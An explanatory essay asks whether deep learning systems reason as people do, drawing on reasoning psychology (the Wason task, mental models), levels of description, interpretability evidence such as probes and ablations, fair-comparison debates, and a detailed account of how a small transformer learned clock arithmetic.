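# Do deep learning systems solve problems the way people reason?

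## Deduction, human reasoning and what a trained network computes

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Trained networks now beat the best people at chess and Go, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open, often by routes that players and mathematicians find strange. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems reason as people do. The dispute is about procedure, meaning the sequence of internal steps that takes a person or a system from a problem to an answer. Two procedures can give the same answer to every problem and still differ. For example, two children can both work out that seven eights are 56, one by adding eight repeatedly and the other by reciting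 a times table.

### Deduction, induction and causal reasoning

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. In *Deductive Reasoning*, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird (1999) gives an example from a power station. A test may continue only if the turbine is spinning fast enough. The turbine is spinning too slowly. Therefore the test must stop. He thinks that a failure to draw this conclusion probably contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. The inference is valid because no possible situation makes both premises true and the conclusion false. A valid inference may still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, as could happen here if the speed gauge is broken.

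Induction goes beyond what the premises contain. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives the example of inferring that a German shepherd's jaw can probably bite through wire because a poodle's can. People accept this inference because they know that German shepherds are bigger, but the conclusion could be false even if the premise is true. Learning from examples, as a neural network does in training, is also induction.

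Causal reasoning concerns what causes what, and what would change if somebody intervened. It overlaps with both deduction and induction. In an example from *Causal reasoning with mental models*, a person can deduce from "A causes B" and "B prevents C" that A prevents C. More often people reason from an effect back to a likely cause, and the conclusion isn't guaranteed to be true. Johnson-Laird describes a study in which participants learned that pulling the trigger fires a certain gun, that someone pulled it, and that the gun did not fire. These statements are inconsistent, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to reject. Participants typically explained the inconsistency by saying that someone had emptied the gun, so there were no bullets in the chamber. When more than 500 of Italy's best school-leavers rated such explanations, they ranked the cause and its effect together as more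 probable than either alone, which violates the laws of probability.

### How people make deductions

The best-known evidence that people don't deduce by applying the rules of logic comes from a puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards on a table show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule holds?

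Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. The cards to turn are therefore the A, which may hide an odd number, and the 7, which may hide a vowel. Turning the 4 is unnecessary because the rule allows a consonant behind an even number. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) recount in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* that five of the 128 students to whom Wason first gave the problem answered correctly; 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. Some participants turned over the 7, found an A, and still insisted that they hadn't needed to turn it. Mathematical training helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, the two groups with the most training scored 39% and 37%, compared with a typical 10%.

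Changing the subject matter helps more. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and looked at the people who made one of the four standard selections. Among these, the correct pair made up 19% of choices for abstract rules about letters and numbers, 29% for everyday rules (about destinations and means of transport, say) and 64% for rules about what people may or must do, such as a rule that beer drinkers must be over 19. All these rules have the form "if p then q", and a reasoner who worked from form alone would do equally well on each. The comparison with the drinking rule is not quite clean, because there participants look for rule-breakers, whereas in the card version they ask whether the rule is true, and looking for rule-breakers points straight at the right cards. The smaller rise for everyday rules is harder to dismiss in this way.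 (Beliefs about the subject matter also sway people, and language models, on other tests of logic.)

Ragni and colleagues also used the wrong answers to test theories of the task. If people judged each card separately, the combinations they chose would vary as much as the popularity of the four individual cards predicts. In one experiment with 351 participants, the choices had an entropy, a measure of how hard they are to predict, of 2.8 bits. The researchers simulated the experiment 10,000 times with independent choices and got an average of 3.13 bits, with no result as low as 2.8. People therefore choose the cards as a set, and any theory that says they choose each card independently is wrong. There are 15 or more theories of this task, a number the researchers call embarrassing, and several of them are consistent with this result.

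People are still capable of logic. Johnson-Laird notes that nearly everyone agrees the rule is false once they see a card that breaks it, but they fail to look for that card.

One main account of human deduction holds that people carry a set of mental rules. The psychologists Lance Rips and Martin Braine developed the best-known versions. In these, a reasoner reduces the premises to their logical form and then applies rules to that form, one step at a time. A typical rule takes "if A then B" and "A" and yields "B". The turbine problem takes more steps. The reasoner supposes that the test is to continue, infers that the turbine must be spinning fast enough, notes that it is not, and concludes that the supposition was false. If people reason this way, inferences with more steps should be harder, and some experiments support this. The turbine inference is harder than the one-step kind, and the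 7 card calls for the same backward move, from "not even" to "not a vowel". One problem with the account is that nobody has an algorithm for reducing ordinary sentences to their logical form. Another is that endless silly conclusions are logically valid. For example, from "the printer has ink" it follows that the printer has ink and the printer has ink. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Deductive reasoning*, concludes that logic alone cannot explain why people draw the conclusions they do.

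Johnson-Laird's own account, the theory of mental models, is that people picture possibilities instead. A mental model represents one way things could be, and its parts are arranged like the parts of the situation. For example, someone might accept that either the market will improve or she won't retire, and then learn that she will retire. The first statement gives two models, and the new fact rules out one, leaving the model in which the market improves. A conclusion is necessary if it holds in every model, and a person can refute it by finding a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. People should therefore make more mistakes when a problem requires more models. Princeton students got about 75% of one set of problems right when the premises left two possibilities open, and under 30% when they left five. Johnson-Laird also assumes that people save effort by representing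 what is true in each possibility and leaving out what is false, and he used this assumption to predict specific errors. In one experiment, participants were told that exactly one of three statements about a hand of cards was true: it holds a king or an ace or both; it holds a queen or an ace or both; it holds a jack or a ten or both. When asked whether the hand could hold an ace, 95% said yes. The correct answer is no, because an ace would make the first two statements true.

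I think these errors are the best evidence in the dispute, because valid rules would not produce them and the theory predicted them before anyone had seen them.

Rips has replied that people may use some faulty rules. Johnson-Laird, himself a party to the dispute, answers that someone would then have to explain which faulty rules people use, and why those. A third group of researchers holds that people mostly weigh probabilities, and *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* finds no real consensus about how people generate conclusions. Psychologists therefore do not yet have a complete account of human reasoning to compare a machine with.

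### How a network computes and learns

At the level of arithmetic, a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For a scanned digit 28 pixels wide and 28 high, the input is 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. For a chess position, numbers mark which piece stands on which square. For text, the program looks up a list of numbers for each word or fragment of a word.

The list then passes through layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear step, commonly replacing a negative total with zero:

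output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The outputs of one layer, its activations, are the inputs of the next. The nonlinear step looks trivial, but without it any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and a single weighted sum cannot compute even "a or b, but not both". With it, two units are enough. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take

max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1).

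The result is 0 if both inputs are false, 1 if just one is true, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are true. Weighted sums and clipping are therefore enough to compute a logical connective, exclusive or, exactly.

Programmers do not normally choose the weights. Training starts from random ones and corrects them a little at a time. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 1 returns 2 when it receives 2. If it should return 6, the training program squares the gap to get an error of 16. It then calculates how fast the error changes as the weight changes, which gives a slope of −16, and shifts the weight by a small fraction of that slope in the direction that lowers the error. With a fraction of 0.01, the weight becomes 1.16 and the output 2.32. After many repetitions the weight settles at 3. Training a large network corrects billions of weights at once in the same way, across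 a vast range of examples that researchers call the training distribution. Language models are first trained to predict the next word of a text. As Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, later rounds reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

What a network learns this way is often called high-dimensional statistical structure. "High-dimensional" means that the lists of numbers are long. A scanned digit, for example, is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. "Statistical structure" means that some combinations of numbers occur often and others hardly ever. A handwritten 8 is closed on the left where a 3 is open, so ink in a given pixel on that side slightly favours an 8. Handwriting varies too much for one pixel to identify the digit. But if each such clue is right 55% of the time and the clues err independently, a majority vote of 101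 clues is right about 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 clues is right more than 99.9% of the time. A weighted sum is a natural way to count these votes, because a network can give better clues larger weights.

The result can be very reliable and still have no short explanation, because no single clue decided it. Its reliability depends on the clues failing independently. A smudge down the left side of the paper spoils hundreds of them at once, and the total then strongly favors the wrong digit.

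### What "statistical" leaves open

Statistical associations, causal models and symbolic procedures are different things, and the claim that networks only add up weak clues while people follow rules or understand causes confuses them. A statistical association is a pattern in the records that helps with forecasting, whatever the reason for the pattern. For example, a falling barometer goes with coming storms. A causal model represents what produces what. Low air pressure both moves the barometer's needle and brings the storm, so pushing the needle down with a finger brings no storm. A symbolic procedure applies explicit rules to symbols in the same way every time, for instance "if the reading is below 990, print STORM". Such a procedure can contain either of the other two, since this rule contains only an association, while an engineer's weather simulation is also symbolic and contains a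 causal model.

Causal models are useful for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* gives the example of asking whether a patient would have survived without the treatment. Answering this requires working out what would follow if only the treatment changed and the patient and circumstances stayed the same. An association between treatment and survival is not enough by itself to answer the question.

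Kempt and Lavie report an argument by Felin and Holweg that language models cannot strictly deduce. According to this argument, computation relates inputs to outputs, whereas people interpret the world through causal theories. Language models lack experience of the world, so they form no causal expectations and therefore cannot strictly deduce. The last step does not follow, because deduction does not require causal understanding. In an example of Johnson-Laird's, someone who knows nothing about atonality can still infer that a piece is nondeterministic from the premises that it is atonal and that anything atonal is nondeterministic. The inference requires only an understanding of "if". Whether language models have a causal picture of the world is therefore a separate question from whether they can deduce.

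A network gets its weights through a statistical process, but the computation it performs after training need not be statistical. Training on examples of "a or b, but not both" can produce weights equivalent to those given above, and a network with such weights computes the connective exactly for every combination of true and false. Researchers found that one small network that had learned addition from examples used a method they could write down as formulas.

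Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, using problems about order. If Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, most people work out link by link that Leo is taller than Zoe. Most people also know that windmills are larger than toasters, but they need no chain for this because they can compare two sizes they have already learned. Pigeons, rats and monkeys pass tests of this general kind, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which procedure produced it. The effect of distance between the two items is better evidence, because items far apart are easy to tell apart on a learned scale but need more steps in a chain, which leaves more room for error.

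Forty people became more accurate as the distance between two items in the order grew when they were tested on seven items whose order they had learned through feedback. On new items, whose relations were shown to them, they became less accurate and slower as the distance grew. Small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) showed the same reversal in accuracy, and so did 15 of 18 large language models. When the researchers erased the direction in the small transformers' activations that encoded an item's rank, answers about familiar items got worse, while step-by-step answers stayed largely intact. Switching off two attention heads per network, which fetch information from elsewhere in the input, damaged the step-by-step answers and left answers about familiar items largely intact.

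The training data determined which procedure a network acquired. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 different orderings of the same items, keeping the design and training method fixed and varying how common each ordering was. The networks memorised the orderings when a few dominated. When all were about equally common, memory was of little use and the networks learned to work through the relations in front of them. Over a broad middle range they learned to do both. The small networks were trained on worked intermediate steps, and they chained the relations in steps they wrote out before answering, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what a network can do in a single pass through its layers.

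### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion about machine reasoning comes from treating three questions as one: whether the answer follows logically from the premises or rules of the problem, whether the system produced it by applying rules step by step, and whether people would have produced it the same way.

Getting the right answer, following logical rules and reasoning like a person do not always go together. A student who turns over the A and the 7 on a hunch has a sound answer but followed no rule. Johnson-Laird describes people who correctly solved a problem about coloured marbles by assuming the wrong half of the statement they were meant to test. A program that checks an argument by listing every combination of true and false follows rules perfectly, but with 30 separate statements it must check more than a billion combinations, which no person would attempt. A machine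 that allowed an ace in the hand of cards would be making the same mistake people make.

Kempt and Lavie prefer to ask whether a machine's reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like". That seems right for judging what a system can achieve. But someone who wants to know where it will fail also has reason to care about its procedure, since two procedures that give the same answers on familiar problems may give different answers on unfamiliar ones.

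A comparison with people also has to specify which human procedure it means, because people reason through the same problem in different ways. Given the marble problem, Johnson-Laird's participants most often drew a diagram of the possibilities and updated it with each new premise. Others turned the premises into a chain of "if" statements, and a few assumed the conclusion was false and looked for a contradiction. A machine could match one of these procedures and none of the others.

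## What would show that a machine reasons differently from a person

The philosopher David Buller points out in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that if one program can do a task, indefinitely many others can produce the same answers. For example, two programs can sort a hand of cards by different methods. Insertion sort takes the cards one at a time and moves each one left past any higher cards. Merge sort splits the hand into single cards and combines them into sorted pairs, then sorted fours, and so on. It combines two piles by repeatedly taking the lower of their front cards. Both programs leave the hand in the same order, so nobody could tell from the finished hand which one had sorted it.

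The amount of work differs, though. Insertion sort makes 7 comparisons on eight cards that are already in order and 28 on the same cards in reverse. Merge sort makes 12 in both cases. With 1,000 cards, insertion sort needs 999 comparisons if they are in order and 499,500 if they are reversed, while merge sort needs about 5,000 either way. Somebody who couldn't look inside the programs could still tell them apart by timing both on ordered cards and on reversed ones.

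### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. The two sorting programs match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, even if they run on the same chip. A card player and a computer that both use insertion sort share an algorithm but implement it differently. Arguments about whether networks reason as people do are mostly about the algorithmic level, since nobody doubts that chips differ from brain tissue.

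Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, recounts how other cognitive scientists proposed parallel schemes. One of these scientists, Zenon Pylyshyn, illustrates his in *What is Cognitive Science?* with three facts about a calculator, each explained differently. Its printing is faint for an electrical or mechanical reason. It takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, though it adds both equally fast, because of the method it uses. Its last digit is sometimes off by one because its storage can hold only so many digits, a limit that two calculators with quite different parts could share. Pylyshyn calls such features, together with the basic operations available to a system, its architecture.

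Pylyshyn's test for whether two systems think alike is correspondingly strict. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also get there by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Buller spells out what "the same steps" means: each intermediate state of one procedure corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and the states follow each other in the same order. He borrows an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a program takes a number n and returns

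(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

Two programs are identical except that at the end one adds n and the other adds 2n − n. They give the same output for every number, but the second takes extra steps. Flanagan thought either formula could count as an explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the two formulas describe incompatible processes inside the computer, and he is right if the question is about procedure.

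Pylyshyn's test is hard to apply in full. Nobody has a complete list of the basic operations of human thought, and a network's weighted sums with clipping are unlikely to match them. A more practical test compares intermediate results at a stated level of detail. For instance, if a person and a network both conclude that Leo is taller than Zoe, the test checks whether both first established that Leo is taller than Owen. They could share that step even if every lower-level operation differed.

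### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers use eight kinds of evidence about a machine's procedure. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are surprising solutions, self-report, whether people can learn the method, error patterns, failure outside the training distribution, effort per problem, probes, and interventions.

A surprising solution is not enough to show that a machine reasons differently from a person. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, often plays along the second line of the board, which a Go proverb calls the route to defeat. But a player who used an ordinary human procedure and carried it further might find the same moves. A solution that looks clever can also come from a less impressive procedure. Halina recounts the case of Betty, a New Caledonian crow that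 bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers thought Betty might understand how hooks work, but later studies found that these crows make hooked tools as part of their natural behaviour. Betty also sometimes modified a tool and then tried to use the wrong end.

Self-reports can suggest a procedure to test, but people readily give false explanations of their own behaviour, as Buckner (2021) documents in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. In patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, an experimenter can show only the right hemisphere an instruction to get up and walk. The left hemisphere, which does most of the talking, then makes up a reason, such as wanting to get a Coke from the kitchen. Most healthy people will also justify a choice they never made when experimenters secretly swap the item they chose for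 another. A language model that says it carried the one when adding may likewise be giving a plausible story. Buckner allows that thinking aloud during a task is more informative than explaining it afterwards, because it can reveal what a person is attending to.

If people can learn a machine's method, it is within human reach, so researchers tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters. Success doesn't show that people already reasoned that way, or that the grandmasters find the machine's moves the same way the machine does. Failure is also ambiguous, because people may understand a method and still find it too long to carry out.

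Error patterns are more informative, because different procedures tend to go wrong in different places. In the 1960s the psychologist R. Conrad found that people who had just seen a row of letters tended to confuse letters that sound alike, which suggests that they had stored the sounds. Human-like errors in a machine, such as a language model's tendency to accept a bad argument with a believable conclusion, are evidence of a shared procedure if rival procedures would not produce them. But a pattern may come from the material instead. Pylyshyn imagines a box that sends English in Morse code as electrical pulses. The double pulse for "i" usually comes before the single pulse for "e", except after the longer signal for "c", when the order is reversed. This pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c" and would disappear if the box sent German, so it reveals nothing about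 how the box works. A language model could likewise pick up human mistakes from the human writing it was trained on.

Failure outside the training distribution shows that a procedure relied on something that held in training but does not hold in general. Flanagan's program returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the first five numbers, so an observer who stopped there would think it repeats its input, but it returns 126 for 6. Real cases include strong Go programs that misjudge encircled stones. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes another case, a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on whether the photograph contained a ruler.

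But an unfamiliar test may also be harder for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet makes the solver count positions, which the models did badly without a tool. One way to decide is to let a model run code to do the counting and see whether it still does worse with the shuffled alphabet.

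Measuring the effort each problem takes can distinguish procedures that give identical answers, as it does with the sorting programs. Researchers usually measure effort in people by response time, and can measure it in language models by the length of the reasoning they write before answering. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight language models the beginning and end of short stories and asked which of two explanations fitted better. After adjusting for item length, Arthur found that seven models trained to reason at length wrote more on the items that took people longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. People also did better on items that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right (82.5% correct) than on those it got wrong (47.8%).

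The match is weak evidence of a shared procedure, because an ambiguous story is likely to be hard for almost any procedure. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, also showed a correlation (0.20), and the gap between it and R1 could be due to chance. Arthur presents the match as a fact about behaviour, not a claim about mechanism.

Response times can mislead even in studies of people alone. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture one place on it and press a button when they could "see" another. They took longer when the second place was further away, and most researchers concluded that mental images have something like real distances in them. Pylyshyn and his colleagues asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, and distance no longer mattered. The earlier delay therefore probably reflected how people understood the task. Buller objects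 more generally that timing can favour one algorithm over another only if each kind of step corresponds to a particular kind of brain state. Without such a link, the same step may take a different amount of time on each occasion.

### Probes and interventions

To use a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, and label each recording with a fact about its input, such as whether a chess king is in check. They then train a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new inputs. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Researchers have found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero this way.

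However, the network may never use the information. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does. Similarly, anyone can read the time of purchase from a shop receipt, but the time doesn't affect the total.

Interventions test whether the network uses the information. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component, often by setting its output to zero, and see which answers get worse. Russin and colleagues did this to two attention heads in each of their small transformers.

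In activation patching, researchers take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a chess position and a copy with one piece removed. They run the network on the copy and save its activations. Then they run it on the original, replacing the activations at one layer and one square with the saved ones. If the network's preferred move shifts towards its move for the copy, the activations at that point carried information that affects the choice. Repeating this for every layer and square gives a map of where the relevant information travels.

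In steering, researchers push a model's activations in a direction they think represents something, such as a preference for safe moves, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If it does, that is good evidence that they have identified the direction correctly, particularly if pushing the other way has the opposite effect.

All three methods have pitfalls. An intervention can put the network into a state it never normally reaches, so a changed answer reflects damage. After an ablation, another component may take over the removed part's function, which makes an important part look unimportant. A procedure may also be active inside a network without determining its answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports chess positions where Leela Chess Zero's network computes the winning move but then chooses another. The best evidence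 comes from combining methods. Researchers write down the procedure they think a network uses and correctly predict what each intervention will do, as they did for a small network that learned clock arithmetic.

Researchers cannot copy one moment of a person's thought into another, as they can with a network's internal states, so they learn about human procedures mostly from errors, response times and people's own reports. Even if they fully decoded a network, they would still be uncertain about the human side of the comparison.

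### The dispute over fair comparison

A machine and a person may also behave differently because they faced different conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence (underlying knowledge or ability) and performance (what someone does with it on a given occasion). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently understand something about falling but control their hands poorly. The distinction can also help confirm a difference in competence. A chimpanzee might fail to speak only because of its vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but no grammar.

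Firestone argues that researchers should take the same care when they compare machines with people. They can limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image-recognition networks are known to misclassify pictures after changes too small for people to see. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of these networks, the changes needed to make them label a cat as a dog also made it look like a dog to people, at least at a glance. Networks also label some patterns of noise as crossword puzzles, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same list picked the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

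In another case, researchers reported that as a patch of a picture shrinks, people can recognise the object in it until the patch reaches a critical size and then abruptly fail, while networks get worse gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When patches were selected by testing networks, the networks showed the abrupt drop too. One difference did hold up when Firestone examined it. Nine networks of a type common in image recognition performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial.

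These adjustments show what a kind of system can do better than they show how a particular one normally works. Many image networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. After training on pictures in which texture was useless, they went by shape, as people do. Firestone concludes that the networks could always have used shape, but their original training didn't require it. But networks with the original training did go by texture, so they are likely to fail where texture is misleading.

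Buckner objects to measuring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human thought, which he calls "anthropofabulation." Critics say that networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that common-sense estimates of human experience are too low. Ten minutes with a new toy might give an infant tens of thousands of examples, counting every change of viewpoint and every replay of the memory during sleep. The exact figure depends on debatable choices about what counts as an example. His point about mathematics is stronger. Some critics reserve "real" learning for those who can formally demonstrate what they know, but he cites research in which typical mathematics students relied on perception and pattern matching more than one would expect. Finding pattern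 matching in a network is therefore not enough to show that it reasons differently from a person doing mathematics.

Millière and Rathkopf identify two further mistakes. The first is to assume that every failure shows a missing ability. In one study people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The second mistake is to assume that a method unlike ours cannot be a real ability. If a network has learned a general algorithm for addition, it can add, even if no person adds that way. A giant table of memorised sums is different, because it fails on any sum not in the table.

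The second argument shows that a machine's procedure can differ from a person's without being worse, but it does not dispute that the two differ. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point for studying machines and object only to making it a requirement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links their concern to "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's term for dismissing an ability because it does not look human.

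Researchers also need evidence when they explain away a failure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that they can invoke performance limits to protect a favoured theory from any result, and that they rarely provide independent evidence for such limits even in people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that they may excuse people's mistakes while counting models' mistakes against them. Some of these explanations are easy to test. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars, and who needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks", so the early failure was due to too little processing.

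### Which people?

People also reason differently from one another, so a critic could say that "differently from a person" has no definite meaning. A child may add on her fingers, while someone with years of abacus training may add a long column by picturing the beads, a method common in some countries and rare in others. Strong chess players immediately recognise arrangements that a novice has to work out piece by piece. Even people with similar backgrounds may differ, as Johnson-Laird's participants did on the marble problem.

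People may reason differently from one another, which is a good objection to comparing a machine with the average person. If half of a group uses one method and half uses another, the average response times may fit neither method, so a machine that matches the average may not match any individual. A correlation of 0.55 between a model's effort and people's is also hard to interpret without knowing how well one group's effort predicts another's.

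A machine's procedure should be compared with the whole range of human procedures, because training changes how people solve problems. Some limits are shared, however. Everyone can hold only a few new items in mind at once and takes a noticeable time over each deliberate step. No expert in any culture would check an argument by listing a billion combinations of true and false, so a program that does so reasons unlike any person. Many other differences separate a machine from only some people. A chess program could choose its moves very differently from a novice but much as a grandmaster does, so a claim that it plays in an inhuman way has to be tested against the grandmaster.

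## A small network that learned clock arithmetic

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, so that 87 + 50 gives 24, and worked out from its weights how it did the addition.

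The network had one attention layer with four heads, followed by a layer of 512 units like those described earlier. It received two numbers and an equals sign, and returned a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 88 comes after 87, or that 87 is eight tens and seven ones. Each symbol had its own list of 128 adjustable values, called its embedding. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

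The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen, as a table of memorised sums would. As training continued, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

### Addition by rotation

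The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found has three steps, which are easiest to follow on an ordinary clock.

First, the network turns each number into an angle. An hour is 30°, so 10 is 300° and 3 is 90°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which together fix a point on a circle. For 10 these are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1.

Next, the network combines the two angles into their sum, using identities from school trigonometry:

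cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for one step, 30° on the clock. For 10 and 3 the results are 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°, which is the position of 1. Subtracting 12 is unnecessary because a 390° turn ends in the same place as a 30° turn.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

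cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1, the highest value a cosine can have, when c is the right answer, but the neighbouring numbers score almost as high. On the clock, 12 and 2 both score 0.87.

The remedy is to use several circles with different step sizes. Suppose each hour on a second circle is 150° instead of 30°, so that the twelve numbers go round five times and have a frequency of 5, compared with 1 on the ordinary clock. Now 12 and 2 are far from 1, but 6 and 8 are close to it. Adding the scores from the two circles gives the following totals for 10 + 3.

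| Candidate | Score, frequency 1 | Score, frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

With 113 numbers the problem is much worse. At any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 0.998, so a network using only that frequency would have to multiply its scores by thousands to be confident, and small errors elsewhere could easily change which answer scores highest. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well at both, but its score at frequency 52 is negative.

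### How the researchers checked it

The first clue came from Fourier analysis, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, like separating a chord into notes. The network's embeddings contained substantial amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas random embeddings would contain a bit of every one. Later parts of the network used five of the six. Most of the 512 units also rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. For 433 of them, a formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation.

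A pattern like this could still be a by-product of some other procedure, so the researchers tested it by altering the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million scores, and its error was about a fifth of the network's own. Most of what the formula left out was therefore noise, and the network carries out the procedure slightly imprecisely. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

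### Why the jump came late

Knowing the procedure also let Nanda and colleagues look for it earlier in training. At various points they removed the five key frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes this made little difference, because the network was using memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies increased the error more and more, so the network was relying increasingly on rotation, but its answers to unseen pairs were still poor. The error on unseen pairs dropped suddenly only after that, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared.

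Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, pushed the networks to switch. Rotation needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it once it works. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that researchers who explained grokking as a competition between the two solutions predicted that a network could also go back to memorising, and experiments confirmed this.

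He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed the early stage in a simpler network. The network first memorised pairs that appeared in both orders, such as 5 + 8 and 8 + 5, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. Then it memorised those too. They also explain why different networks end up with different frequencies. Each unit starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and one that starts out strong and well aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows faster than the others until it dominates.

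For most of this period, the network behaved as if it had only memorised its sums, so somebody who saw only its answers would have missed what else was developing inside it.

### The pizza algorithm

Rotation requires multiplication, since the identities multiply the cosine of one number by the cosine of the other. An attention head can do this because it multiplies each piece of information by a weight that also depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention so that it treated both numbers alike, which removed this way of multiplying. These networks also learned to add perfectly, but by a different method. Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method "clock" and the new one "pizza".

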